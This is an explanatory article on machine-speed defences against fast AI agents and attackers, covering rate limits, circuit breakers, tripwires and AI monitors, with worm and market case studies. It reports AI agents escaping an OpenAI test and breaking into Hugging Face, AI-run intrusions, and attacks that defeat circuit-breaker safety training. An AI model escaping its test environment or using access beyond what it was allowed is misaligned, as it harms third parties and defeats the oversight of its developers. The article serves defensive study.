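# Automated circuit breakers, tripwires and other machine-speed defences against fast AI action

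## What automated defences are and why speed matters

Automated defences limit, stop or flag harmful activity on a computer system without waiting for a person to decide. Stock exchanges, banks and network operators have used them for decades. Companies that run AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as running programs or logging in to websites) now use them too, because an agent can take thousands of actions while a person reads and checks one alert. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described an espionage campaign in which attackers had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work. At the peak the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. At three requests a second, an agent would make 1,800 requests in the ten minutes an analyst might need to read an alert, look up the account behind it and choose a response.

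Peak rates somewhat exaggerate the gap. When AI agents escaped an OpenAI test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, they took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. That is an average of about one every 22 seconds. Most of the actions failed, and speed helped the agents mainly because they could quickly replace each failed attempt, day and night. It also left the defenders with a great deal of evidence to read.

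### The argument from speed

The worry about speed is older than AI agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "speed superintelligence", a mind that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example is a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. In a passage reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a copy running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To that copy, a dropped teacup would seem to take over an hour to reach the carpet. At a million times human speed, a copy could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

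The largest estimates of AI's speed advantage over humans are based on hardware. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* give Bostrom's figure of components ten million times faster than neurons. The AI researcher Andrew Critch used the same number in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, where he asked people to picture humans as nearly stationary, plant-like objects in a world of fast machines. Several of his readers rightly objected to the number. It seems to come from dividing a chip's billion clock ticks a second by the hundred or so times a second that a neuron can fire, but a large AI model needs an enormous number of ticks to produce a single thought. One reader found a hundredfold speed-up plausible and thought the argument mostly held at that figure.

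Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the same range in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he defines powerful AI as acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and running in millions of copies. The speed figure is imprecise, since the essay later describes the machines as hundreds of times faster than humans but taking only ten mental steps for each human one. Running more copies is also different from running faster. Ten people looking for one fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner. The difference hardly matters to the defender when the work divides easily, such as trying a list of passwords on a list of machines.

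Getting from "fast" to "decisive" takes a further argument. A compact version is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. It has four steps:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid change.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to exert meaningful control, because noticing a problem and choosing a response both take time.
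3. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, the future will probably be bad by human lights.

The accompanying analogy is a car's stopping distance, which includes the ground the car covers before the driver reacts. Even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to press the pedal. AI Impacts considers several kinds of speed, including how fast companies develop new AI systems and how fast society changes as a result. Automated defences such as trading halts address only one kind, AI systems acting faster than the people they replace or oppose. They don't help legislatures keep up with the development of AI or its effects on society.

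Critch's readers also raised what is probably the best objection to the argument, that the physical world does not speed up along with the AI. A hijacked drone still flies at a drone's normal speed, and making it move a hundred times faster would take about ten thousand times the energy. An AI that needs people to do things for it has to wait for them. Amodei concedes a version of this and adds that slow software can also hold an AI back. But the objection is weakest where automated defences operate. Copying a file, placing an order or logging in to the next machine involves no heavy moving parts, and an organisation that lets machines make more of its decisions removes some of the human delay.

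### The reply that defenders can automate too

AI Impacts lists the usual reply among its counterarguments: AI will speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, made the case against a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over the world. The technical gains that the scenario assumes, Buterin argued, would also make countermeasures easier to deploy widely. One such countermeasure is real-time sequencing of viruses, which would make it hard for an engineered disease to spread unnoticed. There is practical support for the reply in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's staff used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. (That was analysis of the attack, which is a different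 thing from stopping one.)

The reply assumes that the defender's machines are loyal to the defender. In the AI 2027 scenario, the most capable systems are allied with one another and would also design the countermeasures, so they could deliberately design bad ones. This is a bigger problem for clever defences than for crude ones such as a fixed cap on withdrawals, which does not depend on an AI's loyalty.

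In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the malware analyst Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, argues that both sides are wrong about speed. Attackers automated long before generative AI, and the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds. A language model, which produces 30 to 400 tokens (fragments of words) a second, is slow compared with ordinary code. Hutchins says AI-run attacks were still extremely rare as of September 2026. He recommends defending against any fast attack by putting valuable things out of reach beforehand, since even a fast attacker cannot extract a password from a machine that does not hold it.

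Hutchins is right about worms, but a worm repeats a fixed routine. After a break-in, people have mostly decided where to go next, and an AI agent can now make those decisions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as new only in the operator's speed and autonomy, with otherwise familiar moves. Hutchins argues that a simple script could make those decisions on most networks, and that criminals have not bothered to write one because they already succeed without it. If so, attackers have been slower than they could have been, and AI is only one of the things that could speed them up.

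### Five kinds of defence

The devices that come up in this debate fall into five kinds, which large systems usually combine.

| Defence | What it is | Everyday example | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | A cap, fixed in advance, on how many actions a party may take in a given time | The daily withdrawal limit on a bank card | Before the action that would break the cap |
| Circuit breaker | A rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold | The switch in a household fuse box that cuts the power when the current is too high | During the activity, once the measurement has moved |
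| Tripwire | A signal that legitimate activity should never set off, so that one occurrence justifies a response | Bait money in a bank teller's drawer, which triggers an alarm when someone lifts it | Just after the action that touches it |
| Automatic containment | Cutting off an attacker's or agent's access so that harm stops spreading, before any repair | Fire doors that swing shut when the smoke alarm sounds | After the first harmful action, before the next ones |
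| AI monitor | A model or classifier that reads another AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags or blocks some of them | A spam filter, which does the same job on email | Before or after the action, depending on how engineers connect it |

A rate limit caps activity without any judgement about whether something is wrong. A bank card, for example, stops working at its limit whether the owner or a thief is using it. This bounds the loss in advance, but it also blocks honest customers who have an unusual need to exceed the limit. A circuit breaker lets activity run at full speed until a measurement crosses a threshold, so some damage happens before it trips, and someone has to choose both the measurement and the threshold.

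A tripwire can't stop an attack by itself, but it is valuable because its signal is reliable. Harmless activity sets off most alarms now and then (a false positive), so staff learn to spend time checking before they act. Nobody has an honest reason to take the bait money, so its alarm needs less checking. Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech) makes nearly the same claim about alerts for the theft of stored passwords from a computer's memory, which ordinary users hardly ever trigger by accident. He would connect those alerts directly to containment, so that the machine is isolated and the account locked before anyone investigates. Staff can reconnect a machine that was isolated by mistake, but they can't undo the spread of ransomware across the network.

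Unlike the other defences, AI monitors interpret what an agent is doing, whereas a rate limit only counts actions. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI listed chain-of-thought monitoring among its plans. This checks the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. At Hugging Face, a system that used language models to sort security data first flagged the intrusion. It was similar to an AI monitor, but it watched the company's machines in general rather than a particular AI system. An inline monitor checks each action before it takes effect, which slows every harmless action slightly. An asynchronous monitor reviews actions afterwards, so it doesn't stop harmful ones and other defences must limit the damage.

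Whether a defence acts "before" or "after" also depends on whether one is counting single actions or whole attacks. A decoy file sets off its alarm only after the intruder has opened it, but the attack may have hours left to run. A defence that responds at that point succeeds only if detecting the intrusion, deciding what to do and cutting off access all happen before the irreversible harm. Rate limits, inline checks and the plain prevention that Hutchins recommends mostly avoid this time pressure.

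### Other meanings of "circuit breaker" and "tripwire"

In AI research, "circuit breakers" often refers to a way of training a language model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted a model that could not finish a harmful answer even after a user had got past its refusals. They worked on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes on the way to each word. Their training uses two sets of examples and two penalties, where *r*₀ is the representation in the original model and *r* the one in the new model:

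- on harmful examples, max(0, cos(*r*₀, *r*)), which pushes the new representation to be at right angles to the old one;
- on harmless examples, ‖*r*₀ − *r*‖, the distance between the two, which keeps the model as it was.

The first penalty dominates early in training, and the two carry equal weight by the end. When the finished model starts on a harmful answer, its internal state shifts towards incoherence or refusal. The average success rate of a range of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The method changes the model itself and has no external measure or threshold for stopping activity, so it has little in common with the trading halts that are also called circuit breakers.

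"Tripwire" has another meaning in company safety policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses it for an ability that would make an AI model dangerous enough to require strong safeguards, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a biological weapon. Under these policies, a company promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay if they are not. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks of this type by December 2024. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) uses the term in the same way, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) links such thresholds to responses as drastic as halting development. This process is much slower than stopping an agent in the middle of an action, because people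 test a model and then decide what to do about it.

*Tripwire*, by plex and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives a definition closer to the security sense. It describes a mechanism that detects signs that an advanced AI is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its makers did not intend, and automatically shuts it down. This definition combines detection with shutdown, but the two are worth separating because an alarm can work perfectly without being connected to anything that stops the AI.

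### Accidents, panics and adversaries

Later tests of the training method show how much its success depends on the attacker. Zou and colleagues reported a 9.6% success rate against their Llama model for an attack that alters the numbers representing the input text inside the model. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to attacks of this type and reached 100% against circuit-breaker models. Such attacks need access to a model's internals, which ordinary users of a hosted system lack, and Schwinn allows that the finding may not carry over to more realistic threats. Still, the higher success rate came from a better attack, and Zou and colleagues had themselves observed that some earlier filters work only against attackers who do not adapt.

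A machine-speed defence that has always worked against accidents and panics may still fail the first time someone deliberately works against it. A faulty program that keeps sending the same order will hit whatever threshold is there. In a panic, each person reacts sensibly to what the others are doing, and the reactions feed on each other. A pause can help because it gives people time to find out what is going on, and nobody is trying to defeat it. But an adversary studies the defence and, knowing roughly where the limit lies, can stay below it or set off the alarm on purpose so that the defence shuts down the victim's own business.

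AI agents do not fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI described its models' actions in July 2026 as an unintended by-product of trying to solve a test, which sounds like an accident. But the agents tried thousands of paths and replaced the ones that failed, as an adversary would. For someone designing a defence, intention matters less than whether each failed attempt improves the next one. Many copies of one model might also produce something like a panic if they all react to the same signal in the same way.

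Most of the evidence about these devices comes from financial markets and computer networks, because machines there have acted faster than people for decades and engineers have had to build automatic stops. Markets have precisely timed records of accidents and panics, and the evidence from networks involves adversaries. AI agents have only a short record so far.

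## Working out how much time the defender has

A defence that reacts to an attack has to finish its work before the attack does damage that nobody can undo. As an inequality:

*detection + decision + execution < time to harm*

The attacker's and defender's clocks both start at the first detectable sign of the attack. Detection lasts until an alarm sounds, decision until a person or a program chooses a response, and execution until that response has cut off the attacker. Suppose a thief logs in with a stolen password and finishes copying the customer database 40 minutes later. A company that needs 10 minutes to notice the login, 15 to decide what to do and 20 to lock the account will be five minutes too late.

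One attack can have several deadlines. A company cannot undo the theft of its data, but with good backups it can often recover if the attacker later encrypts its files. The designer has to calculate the available time separately for each kind of harm, since a response too late to stop the theft may still prevent the encryption.

### Why the slowest stage matters most

If a response spends 5 minutes on detection, 10 on decision and 45 on execution, an AI system that decided instantly would cut the total from 60 minutes to 50. Halving the execution time would cut it to 37.5. Under Amdahl's law, a general rule from computer engineering, improving a stage that takes a sixth of the total time can save at most a sixth of that total.

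Marcus Hutchins uses this reasoning against companies that sell AI for reading security alerts. He starts from the average breakout time (the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another) for criminal intrusions in 2025, which the security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported as 29 minutes. If removing the intruder takes 30 minutes, an average human attacker would still reach another machine first, even if an AI sorted every alert within milliseconds. In many organisations removal takes far longer, because the team that reads alerts has no authority to disconnect anything. It has to raise an incident, other departments deliberate over the response, and the whole process can take days. Hutchins says ransomware often strikes after the security team has declared a critical incident but before anyone has begun to act.

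The 29-minute deadline is stricter than the inequality requires. An intruder who reaches a second machine may not have done anything irreversible yet, and a defender who finishes responding at minute 30 might only have two machines to isolate. But breakout can make the response fail. Hutchins describes teams that wipe the machine that raised the alarm without realising that the intruder has already moved on with working passwords. Breakout is probably best treated as the point where containment gets harder and less certain, with the real deadline somewhat later.

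Detection can also be the slow stage. In November 2026 the security consultant David Kennedy described a breach at an unnamed customer in which AI agents stole data and encrypted the company's files within 14 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026). Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) reports that the company took about four and a half hours to notice, and did so only because its systems were failing. Nobody has independently confirmed Kennedy's account. If it is right, even an instant decision and response would not have helped the company, because the attack had finished hours before anyone noticed it.

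Automating the later stages can save a lot of time where people are the bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports that ReliaQuest, another security company, puts average containment time at four minutes with AI agents and 16 hours without automation. Since software can lock an account in seconds, most of the 16 hours must have gone on waiting, checking and deciding. But ReliaQuest sells the automation, and the comparison depends on when it starts timing. If it starts at the alarm, an attack that went unnoticed for a day could still count as contained in four minutes.

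### When the damage doubles

An intruder moving through one company does harm in steps, but the harm from a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can grow exponentially. The defender's time then depends on how fast the number of infected machines doubles. The Slammer worm of January 2003 attacked computers running Microsoft database software. Early on, each copy sent itself to an average of about 4,000 random internet addresses a second, without waiting for replies. At least 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so a copy would hit one about every 14 seconds. Because each new copy started searching at once, the number of infected machines should have doubled about every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take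 one, during the first minute.

Starting from one machine, unlimited doubling gives 2^(*t*/8.5) infected machines after *t* seconds. The worm could not infect more machines than were vulnerable, so a better formula has a ceiling *K*:

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/8.5))

This is the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as the worm wastes more of its attempts on machines it has already infected. With *K* set to 75,000, the two formulas give:

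| Time since release | Unlimited doubling | With a ceiling of 75,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 72,700 |

The unlimited formula passes 75,000 after about two minutes and 18 seconds, and from then on it predicts more infections than there were vulnerable machines. The logistic curve also rises too fast towards the end, because the copies clogged the network connections they needed to spread. At the early rate, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million probes a second, but the observed peak, reached after about three minutes, was 55 million. The researchers' slides, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, show clean doubling for only about the first 40 seconds. Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines.

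Network operators responded quickly by human standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's easily recognised traffic within an hour. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the earliest blocking began long after almost every susceptible machine was infected, so it did not limit the spread. It did reduce the flood of traffic, which helped because Slammer carried no destructive instructions and did its harm by overloading networks. The overload knocked out cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. If the worm had erased disks on arrival, almost all the susceptible machines would have lost their data before the blocking began.

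A faster response helps very little unless it arrives while the attack is still spreading, when it can help a lot. Cutting a response from 60 minutes to 30 would not have saved any machines from Slammer. Cutting it from 60 seconds to 30 would have reduced the number infected from 133 to about 12, if the defenders could have stopped every copy at that moment. The Code Red worm of 2001 took about 37 minutes to double, so one infected machine would have become about three after an hour, and human operators would still have had most of the day before the worm ran out of targets. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms as fast as Slammer have to be automatic. However, Microsoft had released a patch before Slammer appeared, and patched machines were safe no matter how fast it spread.

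### Events faster than human reaction

Slammer left a few minutes in which someone could, in principle, have pulled a plug, but some market events leave people no time at all. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or a dozen or more per trading day across the market. One crash they plot lasted 25 milliseconds.

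A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in checkmate, which is 26 times as long as a 25-millisecond crash. In many activities, the quickest anyone can notice a cue and physically react is about a second. Any response that includes a person's judgement therefore takes a minimum amount of time, however good the software around it is.

Johnson and colleagues also found that the pattern of events changed near these human limits. Among events longer than a second, sizes closely followed a power law, in which doubling the size makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. The fit broke down as they included shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret this as the point where people stop taking part and only machines set prices.

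The proposed explanation is a model of crowding. Each of *N* traders follows rules that react to the last *m* price movements, which allows 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. When there are more strategies than traders, few traders share one, and price swings grow roughly with the square root of *N*. When there are fewer, many traders share each strategy, and the swings grow in proportion to *N*. A hundred times as many traders would then make the swings a hundred times as large, rather than ten times as large. Very fast programs have to be simple and can use little past information, which leaves them few strategies, so they would tend to crowd. If the mechanism is real, many copies of one AI model could crowd in the same way.

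The crashes may have a simpler explanation than a crowd of interacting programs. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes them to market rules and to the aggressive use of one order type, which can sweep through the offers on several exchanges at once. A single large order might then be enough to cause a crash. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) therefore set out to test how often single trades dominate these events. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between explanations may require data on who made each trade. The durations are the same under either explanation, and nobody could have intervened in time. But in the examples Johnson and colleagues plot, the price also recovered almost at once. An event can be far too fast for people to stop and still do no lasting damage, so the inequality has to include the time to harm, not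 just the speed of the machines.

### How fast intruders move now

The best-known measurements of computer intrusions come from security vendors, which have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. The vendors also measure different intervals. CrowdStrike (2026) measures the time from an intruder's first access to movement onto another system, and ReliaQuest uses much the same definition for its own customers. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, measures the time from first access to data theft, in more than 750 major cases between October 2024 and September 2025.

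| Company | What it measures | Latest annual figure | A year earlier | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to another system, criminal intrusions | 29 minutes on average | About 48 minutes | 27 seconds |
| ReliaQuest | First access to another system, its customers | 34 minutes on average | About 48 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Unit 42 | First access to data theft, major cases | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter | 285 minutes | |

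The two 48-minute figures are calculated from the companies' percentages. CrowdStrike announced a 65% increase in speed, and ReliaQuest said that breakout was 29% quicker. These changes are more similar than they look, because a 65% increase in speed means about 40% less time. Both companies' averages were 48 minutes before the change and now differ by only five minutes, which makes them somewhat more believable.

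Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives 72 minutes for "the fastest cases", which KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) defines as the fastest 25% of intrusions. Three quarters of Unit 42's cases therefore took longer. Of the three annual measures, this one comes closest to a time to harm, because data theft cannot be undone. Individual thefts can be far quicker: ReliaQuest's fastest took six minutes, and in one of CrowdStrike's cases data began to leave within four.

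None of these numbers can be used directly in the inequality. They measure time from the intruder's entry, and if the entry looks like an ordinary login, the first detectable sign may come much later and leave the defender with less time. An average is also a poor design target. A response that takes exactly 29 minutes fails against every intruder who is faster than average, which may well be more than half of them, because a few very slow intrusions can pull the average up. The figures also presumably leave out the defenders' best results, because an attacker stopped on the first machine never breaks out.

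CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that one criminal group had gone from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks it saw on flaws with a public demonstration came within 48 hours of the demonstration's release, so the time for installing patches is shrinking too. Comparisons with earlier editions need care because CrowdStrike used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard and now includes automated ones (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink*, 2026).

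### How much of the speed comes from AI

All three companies credit AI with at least part of the acceleration. CrowdStrike counted 89% more activity by attackers who use AI, and Unit 42 saw attackers use AI for reconnaissance, phishing and writing scripts. ReliaQuest reports that 80% of ransomware groups used automation, AI or both, but that figure would include any group that used conventional scripts without AI. Even if fast attackers use AI, that doesn't show that AI made them fast. Testing this would require comparing AI-run and human-run intrusions into similar networks, and Hutchins looked for such a comparison and found nothing reliable.

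Hutchins makes a good argument from CrowdStrike's own chart. Average breakout times fell steadily from 2021 to 2025, but ChatGPT, the first mass-market generative AI product, appeared only at the end of November 2022, so something else was speeding attackers up before then. CrowdStrike (2026) concedes a similar point about a different measure, noting that the shrinking delay before attackers exploit new flaws "predates the emergence of frontier AI models". However, the early decline doesn't show that AI has contributed nothing since, because AI could have taken over from earlier causes without visibly changing the trend in annual averages.

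Hutchins's other arguments, about automatic worms and slow language models, concern work that was already automatic. WannaCry, the ransomware worm that Hutchins stopped in 2017, could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". But AI agents also take over decisions from people, and people are much slower than worms. At 30 to 400 tokens a second, an agent writes a 500-token plan in one to 17 seconds, which is far too slow for a worm but very fast compared with a person who has to read the output of the last command and think.

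The claim that AI-run attacks are extremely rare was reasonable in September 2026, but it has aged worst. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a "marked rise" since September, with victims in several sectors. In the same week, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption (*Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, The Hacker News, 2026). Five cases is a small number for a country,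 but Italy's response team described campaigns in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such attacks are extremely rare.

Newer models have also made one of Hutchins's main pieces of evidence out of date. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. Hutchins estimated the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough to hire several human operators. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 two AI models had solved the hardest test network the institute has built, which had no planted flaw. The NCSC called this a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risk. The three-in-ten result is no longer a good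 guide to what AI attackers can do, although tests on simulated networks still don't measure breakout time in real ones.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes the most informative real case so far, a ransomware attack in which AI agents did in less than ten hours what Unit 42 estimates would take people about two weeks. That is at least eight times faster if the two weeks are 80 working hours, and 34 times if people worked round the clock. Yet ten hours is much longer than the 72 minutes in which the fastest quarter of Unit 42's earlier intrusions reached data theft. The agents seem to have used their speed to do more, going through many systems and writing the attacker an 80-page report. The case therefore doesn't show that every deadline a defender faces has shrunk by the same factor.

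The breach supports Hutchins's argument about prevention. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) notes that the agents used more than 50 known techniques and little that was new. Existing restrictions on who could change the company's code blocked an attempt to install backdoors. The NCSC likewise found that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. An organisation can fix these weaknesses before an attack begins.

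Human oversight can slow an attacker's agents down. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* explains that in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, the attackers had a human check each phase before the next one began. If an agent performs several operations a second but then waits an hour for approval, the defender has that hour to respond. Palo Alto Networks expects attackers to need these approvals less and less, and a defence that depends on the wait would then fail even if the models got no faster.

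When attackers get faster, detection can speed up more than the other two parts of the response. The Italian team found that each of an agent's actions looks like normal traffic on its own, so the defender has to recognise a pattern in their frequency, origin, volume and order. An agent that works ten times as fast produces the pattern ten times sooner, so an automatic detector may keep pace to some extent. It may also have more harmless traffic to sort through, since ordinary companies now run agents too. A faster attack doesn't speed up a manager's approval of a shutdown or the work of replacing stolen passwords across hundreds of machines.

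## Limiting the rate of action in advance

A defender who cannot respond faster may still be able to slow the attack. If a bank lets each customer withdraw £300 a day, a thief with a stolen card needs ten days to take £3,000, and the owner has ten days to notice. The limit works even if nobody recognises the thief. In the inequality, a rate limit lengthens the time to harm without changing the response time. It does nothing when a single action does all the damage, so an agent limited to one deletion a day can still delete the customer database.

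### The token bucket

A common way to build a rate limit is the token bucket, which the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* defines by a refill rate *r* and a capacity *B*. (These tokens are permits, and have nothing to do with the fragments of words that language models produce.) Applied to an agent, it works like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with *B* tokens in it.
2. The system adds *r* tokens a minute and throws away any that would overflow.
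3. Each action uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the system delays the action until a token arrives, or refuses it. (Network engineers sometimes let the excess through with a mark that gives it low priority, which would not hold back an attacker.)

If a bucket holds ten tokens and gains one a minute, an agent can take its first ten actions within a few seconds and one a minute after that. Pausing for five minutes lets it save up five tokens, but pausing for a day still gives it only ten. The bucket stores tokens because honest users tend to work in bursts.

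The agent can use only the tokens that were in the bucket at the start and those added later, so it can take at most *B* + *rt* actions in *t* minutes. The table gives this limit for a 30-minute response and for the four and a half hours that David Kennedy's customer reportedly took to notice its breach.

| Limit | Most actions in 30 minutes | Most actions in 4.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tight: 10 tokens, 1 more a minute | 40 | 280 |
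| Loose: 1,000 tokens, 1,000 more a minute | 31,000 | 271,000 |
| 100 agents, each with its own tight limit | 4,000 | 28,000 |
| No limit, one agent at 3 actions a second | 5,400 | 48,600 |

The loose limit has no effect on an agent that takes three actions a second, because the agent never reaches it. Separate limits also add up, so a hundred agents, each with a tight limit, can do nearly as much in half an hour as one agent with no limit. To put a firm bound on total actions, a designer has to make all the agents share one bucket.

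A company can use the same formula to choose the bucket's capacity, *B*, and refill rate, *r*. If it can tolerate losing 100 customer records and needs 30 minutes to respond, *B* + 30*r* must be at most 100. A capacity of ten tokens and a refill rate of three a minute would meet this limit. The slower the response, the more the refill rate matters relative to the capacity. Engineers can also require each action to take a token from each of two buckets, a small one that caps the peak rate and a larger one that refills slowly and caps the long-run average.

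A limit that refills still lets the total number of actions grow until someone notices the attack. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been limited to one action a minute, they could still have taken more than 6,000 actions in their four and a half days. The limit works without detection, but someone must eventually detect the attack to stop it.

### The virus throttle

Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Bristol tried this kind of limit on real worms. The idea dates from Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002), which pointed out that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine connects more slowly, and often to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson therefore limited only connections to new machines, which left most ordinary traffic alone.

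In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) turned the idea into working software. The software keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses and lets connections to them through at once. When the list is full, a connection to any other address joins a queue. Once a second, the software releases the connection at the front of the queue and adds its address to the list in place of the oldest one. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the software blocks all further connections from the machine. This last rule is a circuit breaker triggered by the length of the queue.

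A worm that tries *s* new addresses a second should fill the queue in about 100/(*s* − 1) seconds. For a test worm making 20 attempts a second, the formula gives 5.3 seconds. The measured time was 5.44 seconds, and the worm made five connections before it was stopped. Faster worms were stopped sooner, often much sooner than the formula predicts, perhaps because their attempts came in bursts. The 2001 worm Nimda was stopped after a quarter of a second and made one connection. Slammer was stopped after 0.02 seconds and made none.

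A worm could avoid the halt by trying only one new address a second, but it would then spread very slowly. At that rate, each copy of Slammer would have needed about 16 hours to hit a vulnerable machine, instead of about 14 seconds. Blocking began within an hour, which was far too late for the real worm. If every machine had had a throttle, Slammer would probably still have been on only the first machine by then.

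Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, put Nimda's rate at about 400 new machines a second. A limit of one a second would therefore stretch a day's spread to more than a year. Twycross and Williamson give the rate as about 200 a second in one place and 120 in another, so the same spread would take four to seven months. Even four months would be long enough to write and install a patch.

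There is less evidence about how the throttle affects honest users. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no problems, and a larger trial had found no noticeable slowdown by the time Twycross and Williamson wrote. They also replayed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network through a simulated throttle. Most of it passed without delay, and none was misclassified as a worm. These were preliminary results from the inventors' own company. Web pages can now load material from dozens of addresses, so a list of five would probably be too short.

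The throttle's bigger weakness is that it restrains only the machines that run it. Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, calculated that throttling half of all machines slows a worm by a factor of two, and throttling 90% slows it by a factor of ten. In general, if a share *α* of machines have a strict throttle, the slowdown is about 1/(1 − *α*), because the remaining machines still attack at full speed. Even with a tenfold slowdown, Slammer would have reached nearly all its targets in roughly half an hour, before most of the blocking began.

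Twycross and Williamson's experiment with 16 computers roughly matches the formula. Without throttles, Nimda infected all 16 in a little over 20 minutes. It took slightly less time when a quarter or half of the machines had throttles, although the formula predicts a longer time. The difference may be due to chance, because the network was so small. With throttles on three quarters of the machines, Nimda had infected only about half the machines in the same time and had not infected them all after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread. Worm traffic fell more steadily, by about a quarter with throttles on 25% of the machines, more than half at 50% and about 90% at 75%.

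Owners also have little reason to install a throttle, since it protects other people's machines from theirs. Brumley and colleagues found that a machine with a throttle was just as likely to catch the worm as one without. AI agents raise the same problem, because a company that hosts a model can limit all of its customers, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on private hardware has no such limit. A limit on the target works better in this case. If a database gives each login at most 50 records an hour, the limit applies no matter who runs the agent. The agent also can't switch the limit off, whereas an infected machine might switch off a throttle that runs on it.

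### Speed bumps and batches in markets

Balthrop and colleagues thought rate limits could help wherever an attack or a chain of failures moves faster than people can respond. Stock exchanges have used related devices on a different problem, which economists call latency arbitrage. When a share's price changes on one exchange, the prices traders have posted on other exchanges are briefly out of date. Traders who are very slightly faster than others race to buy or sell at the old price before whoever posted it can cancel.

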